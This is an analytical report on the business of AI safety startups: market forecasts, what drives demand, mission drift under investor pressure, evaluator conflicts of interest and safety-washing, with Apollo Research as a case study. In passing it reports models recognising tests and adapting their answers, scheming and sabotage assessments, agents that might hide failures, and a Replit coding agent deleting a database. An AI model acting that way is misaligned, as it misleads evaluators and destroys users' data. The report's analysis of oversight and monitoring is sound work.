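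Being acquired can bring a company's tool to far more users, but it is awkward for a company whose customers pay for an outsider's opinion. Goodfire is one of the four groups that OpenAI has admitted to assess its models. OpenAI's rules for these assessors cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, but Goodfire could no longer assess OpenAI as an outsider if OpenAI bought it.

### How large the market might be

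The most optimistic forecast comes from Juniper, which invests in companies in the market it is forecasting. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways used this forecast in their briefing, which the Social Market Foundation, a British think tank, co-published. The research firms Gartner, Forrester and Dell'Oro have also made forecasts. Forrester's appears in *AI Governance Software Spend Will See 30% CAGR From 2024 To 2030*, and ISE Magazine's *New Report Projects $8 Billion Opportunity for AI Systems Security by 2030* gives Dell'Oro's figures. The UK government has estimated the size of its domestic market, and Pinsent Masons' *UK government outlines actions to facilitate AI assurance market growth* summarises the estimate.

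| Forecast | What it counts | Starting point | Forecast size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juniper | AI assurance technology: software, hardware and services | $1.6bn (2023) | $276bn (2030) |
| Gartner | Software and platforms for securing AI | $2.8bn (2026) | $4.8bn (2027), $7.7bn (2028) |
| Dell'Oro | Security for AI systems | Almost nothing | Nearly $8bn (2030) |
| Forrester | Off-the-shelf AI governance software | About $3.3bn (2024, inferred from 30% annual growth) | $15.8bn (2030) |
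| UK government | AI assurance in the UK | Over £1bn (2024) | £6.5bn (2035) |

Juniper's forecast requires growth of about 109% a year for seven years. At that steady rate, the market would be worth about $14.5 billion in 2026, five times Gartner's figure. Spending would have to grow sixfold in both 2029 and 2030 to get from Gartner's $7.7 billion in 2028 to Juniper's $276 billion in 2030. Gartner expects growth to slow from 83% in 2026 to 69% in 2027 and about 61% in 2028. If growth then stayed at 61%, the market would reach about $20 billion in 2030.

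The two firms measure different things, so this comparison exaggerates their disagreement. Gartner includes tools that protect AI applications, control how people use AI, or keep track of a company's AI systems, but puts nearly half of the spending under "other". Juniper's definition also includes alignment techniques, secure hardware, professional services and digital identities for AI agents. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways say that much of this technology was at an early stage or did not exist yet. Juniper also defines assurance broadly when it looks for founders. MATS's *Juniper Ventures*, which describes a training stream that the fund runs, includes energy and physical networking in assurance.

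Even a broad definition of the market can hardly explain Juniper's figure of $276 billion. Forrester expects its $15.8 billion market to make up 7% of all spending on AI software in 2030, which puts the total at about $226 billion, less than Juniper's figure for assurance alone. Hardware and services could account for some of the difference, but buyers would still have to spend about as much on assurance as on the software it protects.

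Proponents also use a rule of thumb from IT security, which typically takes 5–10% of a company's IT spending. Dell'Oro thinks businesses could spend $400 billion on AI in 2030, so the same share would give an assurance market of $20–40 billion. This seems reasonable as an upper range. Companies built up their security budgets over decades of attacks and legislation, and Dell'Oro expects AI security to take only about 2%. Total AI spending would have to be nearly $2.8 trillion for Juniper's figure to be 10% of it.

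Forecasts that use the same terms can also cover different products. Gartner expects companies to spend $275 million on AI governance platforms in 2026, less than a tenth of what Forrester's forecast implies for governance software in 2024. A founder who uses either number in a pitch should check whether it covers their product.

The UK estimate is based on existing firms. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI*, a report from the British technology department (DSIT), drew on an industry survey, interviews and an economic analysis. It found about 524 firms with more than 12,000 staff. The average firm generates around £2 million and employs about 23 people, so many are probably too small to interest venture investors. The government's forecast for 2035 implies growth of about 18% a year. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways calculated that British firms could earn £18 billion a year by 2030, nearly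 three times the government's 2035 figure, if they won the same share of the market Juniper estimated as they had of cybersecurity.

A market of $8 billion or $20 billion would be large enough for several successful companies, so the case for safety startups does not depend on Juniper being right. The exact size matters less than how much of the money goes to work that also applies to extreme risks. Most of the spending Gartner itemises goes to controlling how staff use AI and protecting applications from attack. Companies that look for deception in advanced models would have a smaller market.

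### What makes customers pay

Some customers buy after a security breach. In 2021 Charles Cooper, who leads the programming language Vyper, accidentally introduced a flaw into its compiler, which turns code into computer instructions. Two years later attackers used the flaw to take more than $60 million from Curve, a cryptocurrency exchange, and other projects. Cooper later co-founded Sequent, and Curve became its first paying customer. OpenAI's interest in Goodfire also followed security breaches. But a breach mainly creates demand for protection against similar breaches, and that demand comes too late to prevent the first one.

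Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways therefore argue that governments have to create some of the demand. Companies do not know what future laws will require or which tools customers will want, and it is risky to develop something that nobody is buying yet. They compare this to climate policy, where emissions standards led firms to invest in cleaner technology, while a duty only to report emissions would have achieved far less. They proposed a three-year timetable for mandatory standards, limited to AI that poses significant risks, and stricter rules for AI that the government buys. They also proposed £10 million in early research grants and £50 million for prizes and other payments that depend on results. One prize would go to a method for proving facts about a model without revealing private data, which could reassure firms that now refuse to show auditors their systems.

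Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways concede that the UK's voluntary standards were not ready to become law, and they recommend frequent reviews to keep up with the technology. A law passed too early could require companies to buy tests that do not work.

Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate those models, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission has been able to fine developers who break these rules since August 2026. A California law has required large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026. Both laws give developers a reason to test more, but they apply to few companies, and neither requires them to hire an outside firm. Forrester's forecast suggests that regulation matters more for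 governance software, where many kinds of businesses need records to show that they comply.

Insurance could have a similar effect if insurers charged more, or refused cover, when a company had not tested its AI. The AI Underwriting Company relies on this connection between standards and insurance. But to set a fair price, an insurer needs to know how often AI systems fail and how much the failures cost, and there are few past claims to learn from. Exona is trying to provide this missing information. Insurance is also better suited to ordinary losses than to a catastrophe that would bankrupt both the company and its insurer.

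Large buyers can require tests in their contracts without waiting for a new law, and Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways want the British government to do this. The UK's £11 million fund is close to what they requested for early research grants, but far below the £50 million they proposed for payments by results. A grant can help a startup build a prototype, but the startup still has to find a buyer for the finished product.

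## How commercial pressure can turn a safety company away from safety

Mission drift is a company's gradual move from the safety work it was founded to do towards work that pays better. In *The case for AGI safety products*, Hobbhahn imagines a company that starts by selling safety evaluations to frontier developers. The same customers also want tests of how capable their models are, and reinforcement learning environments, simulated tasks that a model practises to improve. This work pays better, so the company does more of it. It ends up helping developers train stronger models, with much the same staff and skills it began with.

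A monitoring company can drift into improving AI capabilities, since software that records an agent's failures can also show developers where the agent lacks ability. Or a company may find that the few frontier developers are too small a market and build a different product for ordinary businesses, with no clear argument that this work will help make more advanced AI safe. The product may be good, but the staff no longer do the research that justified the company.

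Hobbhahn worries about his own judgement under commercial pressure because, he writes, almost every choice of profit over safety comes with some argument that it will help safety in the long run. Selling training environments might fund more safety research, and building monitors for ordinary faults might teach a team to build better monitors in general. He thinks both arguments can be true, which makes it hard to notice when they are false. BlueDot calls mission drift "often a feature rather than a bug" when the original mission was poor. That may be right for a tool that nobody needs, but a founder who accepts it needs some test besides revenue to tell whether a new mission is better or just easier.

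### What an investor needs from one company

Investors can add to this pressure even if they care about safety. Suppose a venture fund has $50 million to invest, wants $150 million back, and expects $100 million of that to come from a single success. If the fund still owns 8% of that company when someone buys it, the price has to be $1.25 billion ($100 million ÷ 0.08), the same as Goodfire's valuation in February 2026.

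Suppose this company tests frontier models and has five possible customers, all of them developers. If a buyer would pay ten times its annual revenue, the company needs revenue of $125 million, or $25 million a year from each developer. If each paid $2 million instead, it would take in $10 million a year and sell for about $100 million. A small team could do useful work for years on that income, but the fund's share of the sale would be only $8 million. To satisfy the fund, the company has to sell the five developers much more than safety tests or find nearly sixty more customers at $2 million a year each. Hobbhahn's examples of drift start from this choice.

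A startup that spends more than it earns must soon raise money again, and the next investors will ask how it can grow. This puts pressure on the company even if its current investor is a fund with 8% of the votes, which cannot order it to change course. A commenter on AE Studio's post warned that many founders naively copy their investors' appetite for risk, even though a fund spreads its risk over many companies and a founder has only one. If a safety company gambles on a larger market and loses, it also ends work that a smaller business could have continued.

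### When the company under test pays the tester

Evaluators, auditors and certifiers face a further problem because their customers usually want to pass. Some customers buy an audit to find faults, but others only need a certificate to show to a regulator or a client, and for them the best auditor is quick, cheap and lenient.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested whether different rules could make auditors more honest. They worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain factories had to hire an auditor every year to measure their air and water pollution. The factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, although proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

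The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. For a randomly chosen half, the researchers assigned the auditors and paid them a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the repeat visits earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

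Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution as within the legal limit, often just below it. The new rules made such false reports 80% less likely. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully at the plants that did not choose or pay them. Plants under the new rules also cut pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated a benefit of $7,300 per plant at a cost of $1,300. Gujarat has required random assignment of auditors since 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* adds that the regulator also accepted the advice to fix fees in advance.

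The problem with Gujarat's old audit system applies to AI more readily than the solution does. The system had strict formal rules. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose their licence for false reports. Misreporting was still widespread while the plants chose and paid their auditors, and AI companies normally choose and pay their evaluators too.

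But nobody has agreed on a limit for deception by an AI model comparable to the legal limit for pollution in a water sample. A second team can measure a water sample in the same way as the first. It could also rerun an evaluator's tests on a saved copy of the model, but that would expose invented results, not badly chosen tests. The regulator in Gujarat could cut off a plant's electricity. It also had dozens of audit firms to assign, whereas few organisations can test a frontier model for scheming, and each needs time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in such complex settings and caution that their results may not apply to other industries. They introduced the changes together, so they cannot say how much each one mattered, although reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began.

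A recent dispute in ordinary data security concerns the same weakness. Delve, a startup founded in 2023, sells software that uses AI to help companies obtain security certificates quickly. In March 2026 an anonymous writer called DeepDelver accused it of faking compliance, and Analytics Drift reports the allegation that 493 of 494 audit reports were 99.8% identical. DeepDelver's *Delve* describes a process that mostly required customers to click "save" on forms that already contained the answers. Delve denies the allegations. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), Delve says that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions and that the supposed evidence was standard templates.

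Delve and the startup programme Y Combinator parted ways in early April. If the allegations against Delve are true, investors missed the problem when they valued the company at $300 million in July 2025. IANS Research warns that companies relying on flawed certificates may also be liable. AI safety certificates would be even harder to check, because AI safety auditors lack the established standards that security auditors use.

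### Safety-washing

A seller can also mislead buyers with genuine test results. Safety-washing means presenting a product, company or policy as making AI safer when it does little or nothing to make AI safer. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared dozens of models' scores on safety tests with their scores on tests of general capability. More capable models did better on many of the safety tests. A developer could therefore train a larger model, report its higher safety score and present ordinary progress as a safety achievement. A startup could likewise take credit for an improvement that its customer would have got from the next model anyway.

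Ren and colleagues wanted safety research to aim at goals separable from general capability. A buyer can apply the same idea by asking whether a product improves a model's score when the model's general ability stays the same.

Since then, evaluation awareness has also made scores harder to interpret. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) describes this as a model's ability to tell a test from real use and adapt its answers. Apollo has also found that models appear more aligned when they reason about oversight. A more capable model might therefore score well partly because it is better at recognising the test. An evaluator who investigates this may have to tell a paying customer that its model's good score means little.

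AE Studio expects safety-washing to increase as more people worry about AI, and notes that charities and governments do it too. It thinks serious companies should enter the market and compete. That could work if buyers can tell a good test from a bad one. Otherwise, serious companies are at a disadvantage because they have higher costs and less flattering results to sell.

### Whether donors distort less than customers

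Kat Woods, who gives career advice to people entering AI safety, tells would-be founders that they can start a company but should try a non-profit first. Woods expects customers to distort an organisation's aims much more than donors do, because donors, unlike most customers, usually want to improve the world. Woods accepts that charities also adapt their work to please donors. But if research is so expensive that only a handful of donors could fund it, and those donors have turned the founder down, Woods thinks a company may be the only real option left.

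A commenter with long experience of charities disagreed, arguing that most new charities have no effect on the problem they work on. The commenter added that even an excellent evaluation achieves nothing if AI developers never adopt it, so learning to sell it is part of the safety work. Woods replied that the evaluation may well measure nothing relevant to extreme risks, and that the typical AI safety company probably makes catastrophe slightly more likely. Both think most organisations fail, but they disagree about how much harm a failed company does. An unused evaluation does little damage, but one that gives false reassurance, or that developers use to train stronger models, could be worse than no evaluation.

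Another commenter on BlueDot's post wrote that companies founded to make AI safer have nearly always abandoned that aim and done harm, so any new one should first have to prove its integrity. BlueDot replied that it did not know of enough examples to call this a pattern. Its post argues that grants also distort research, because researchers chase prestigious publications, try to please grant-makers and build empires. In the discussion, BlueDot cited estimates that AI capabilities receive about 250 times as much funding as safety. With so little money going to safety, it thinks finding projects that could do a great deal of good matters more than avoiding any that might do harm.

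BlueDot is right that there are few cases, but that also means there is little evidence that safety companies usually stay focused on safety. The funding ratio justifies bets that may achieve nothing, but it is a weaker reason to accept bets that might increase the danger, such as a company that could end up selling training environments.

### OpenAI and Anthropic as precedents

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit and created a profit-making arm in 2019 to help pay for computing power. Its non-profit board had the legal power to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so in November 2023. But most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Altman returned within days.

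Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021 as a safety-focused company. Anthropic argues that studying the dangers of the most capable models requires access to them, and that a safety-minded developer at the frontier can influence policy and the rest of the industry. BlueDot's side agrees that Anthropic now clearly speeds up frontier AI, but credits it with using its position to argue for limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the statement accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause.

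OpenAI and Anthropic differ considerably from a business that sells safety tools. Frontier developers need billions of dollars for computing, and they sell the technology whose dangers they warn about. A toolmaker can start with a few million dollars and doesn't need to train a frontier model. If it drifts from safety, it will more often waste talent or give false reassurance than build something dangerous itself. But a toolmaker is more vulnerable to pressure from its customers. An evaluator with only five possible customers has a strong reason not to offend any of them, while OpenAI and Anthropic have so many that they can withstand losing one.

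### Apollo Research

Apollo Research is a closer comparison, and its chief executive, Hobbhahn, described the danger before the company took investors' money. In a comment on Eric Ho's 2023 list of company ideas, he wrote that Apollo had spent time weighing whether to be a nonprofit or a for-profit. He feared that a company that built a product only to fund research might keep moving talented people to the product, because the company needed it to survive. An evaluator of frontier models might notice that many more customers used weaker models and would pay well for tests of their own applications.

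He also thought these decisions would be easy to justify at the time and hard to undo later. Some investors would have joined only for the product, and some employees would only want to ship it. He therefore advised founders to make sure their business and safety goals would stay compatible when things got hard, to build a team that could resist profit incentives, and to accept money only from funders who fully supported the mission.

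Apollo became a PBC in January 2026. It said that demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly and would be hard to meet at scale as a non-profit (Apollo Research, 2026). Hobbhahn also believed that the incentives had changed since late 2024. Researchers had begun to see early versions of failures that theorists had predicted, such as scheming. Ordinary users sometimes encountered them too, as when an AI agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a database.

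The new company reserved one of its three board seats for a "mission director", who is independent of Apollo and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his forecasts about AI, took the seat. Apollo plans a second such seat if the board grows to six. The company bought the non-profit's intellectual property at a price set by an outside firm it had hired, so the charity was paid for what its donors had funded. Donors still support Apollo's policy work and some of its research. Fifty Years led the first investment round, and because investors offered more than Apollo wanted to raise, Apollo had some choice about whose money to take.

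A separate product team later built Watcher, the monitor for coding agents. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s product vision* (2026) presents Watcher as the first stage of a longer plan. Apollo next wants to secure teams of agents that work together, and eventually companies made up of agents, where a badly chosen incentive could teach the agents to hide their failures. For now, Apollo advertises Watcher as a way for engineers to work fast without giving up security. Its customers are therefore largely the ordinary businesses that Hobbhahn had warned about, and he defends this by arguing that monitoring their agents will also help with more advanced ones.

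Apollo Research has continued its research alongside its product. Its *Scheming research* includes a July 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for deception and sabotage. The company also says that the research and product halves of its monitoring team learn from each other, and that it publishes findings to help frontier developers improve their own monitors.

In October 2026 Apollo Research announced that it would focus mainly on embedded evaluations when assessing developers' monitoring systems, because these give a fuller picture. In an embedded evaluation, outside assessors have deep and lasting access to a developer. They would check specific safety claims and report publicly on what they found. This took Apollo closer to the frontier, the opposite of the drift Hobbhahn had feared in 2023.

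Apollo has been a PBC for less than a year, though, and it raised money easily. It would face a harder test if Watcher sold badly and the product team needed the researchers' time. Embedded evaluations also make Apollo more dependent on the developers it assesses, as its dispute with OpenAI over access showed. Since Anthropic and OpenAI supply monitors for their own coding agents, Apollo judges monitoring systems that compete with its own product. It may intend to judge them fairly, but readers of its reports should know about the conflict.

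### What might keep a company on course

In 2023, Eric Ho recommended that companies become public benefit corporations, although that status permits directors to put safety first but does not require it. He thought the crisis at OpenAI would make investors wary of anything more unusual, and he saw little need for stronger controls at companies that posed little catastrophic risk themselves. Apollo's experience suggests he was too pessimistic about investors, who wanted to invest more than Apollo needed despite the mission seat.

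The mission seat gives Apollo an insider who can object early, but the other directors can outvote one mission director on a board of three, or two on a board of six. A stronger version would give mission directors a veto over a short list of decisions, such as selling the company or starting to sell training environments. Even a veto has limits if staff and investors can leave, as OpenAI's board discovered. A veto would work best at a company with enough money to survive without the deal its directors refused.

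Choosing sympathetic investors helps with disagreements about strategy, but a sympathetic fund still has to repay its own backers. Raising less money may do more to ease the pressure. If the fund in the earlier example needed only $10 million from its 8% share, a sale at $125 million would be enough. AE Studio has suggested that safety startups could put a little of their equity into a common trust, so that all would gain if one did very well. That could make founders less desperate for their own company to grow, but it would not lower the return investors expect.

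Conflict-of-interest rules can address specific kinds of drift away from safety. Duflo and colleagues note that US law restricts the other services that auditors and credit-rating agencies may sell to the companies they assess. A similar rule for AI could stop an evaluator from selling training environments to a developer whose models it tests. The evaluator would lose some of its best-paid work and would probably need higher fees or grants to compensate. Gujarat's old safeguards suggest that such rules may achieve little if the customer can still shop around for a lenient evaluator.

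Pooled payment would reduce evaluators' incentive to please the developers they assess. Frontier developers would pay into a common fund, and an independent body would choose the evaluators, pay them fixed fees and have a second team repeat some of their tests. A developer that expected bad results would have little reason to join, so a law would probably have to require participation. Developers would also control access to their models unless the law covered that too. A simpler step is to pay evaluators in full before they report. In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with credit-rating agencies that required upfront payment. AI developers could adopt the same practice without a law, although an evaluator that hoped for another contract would still have a reason to be lenient.
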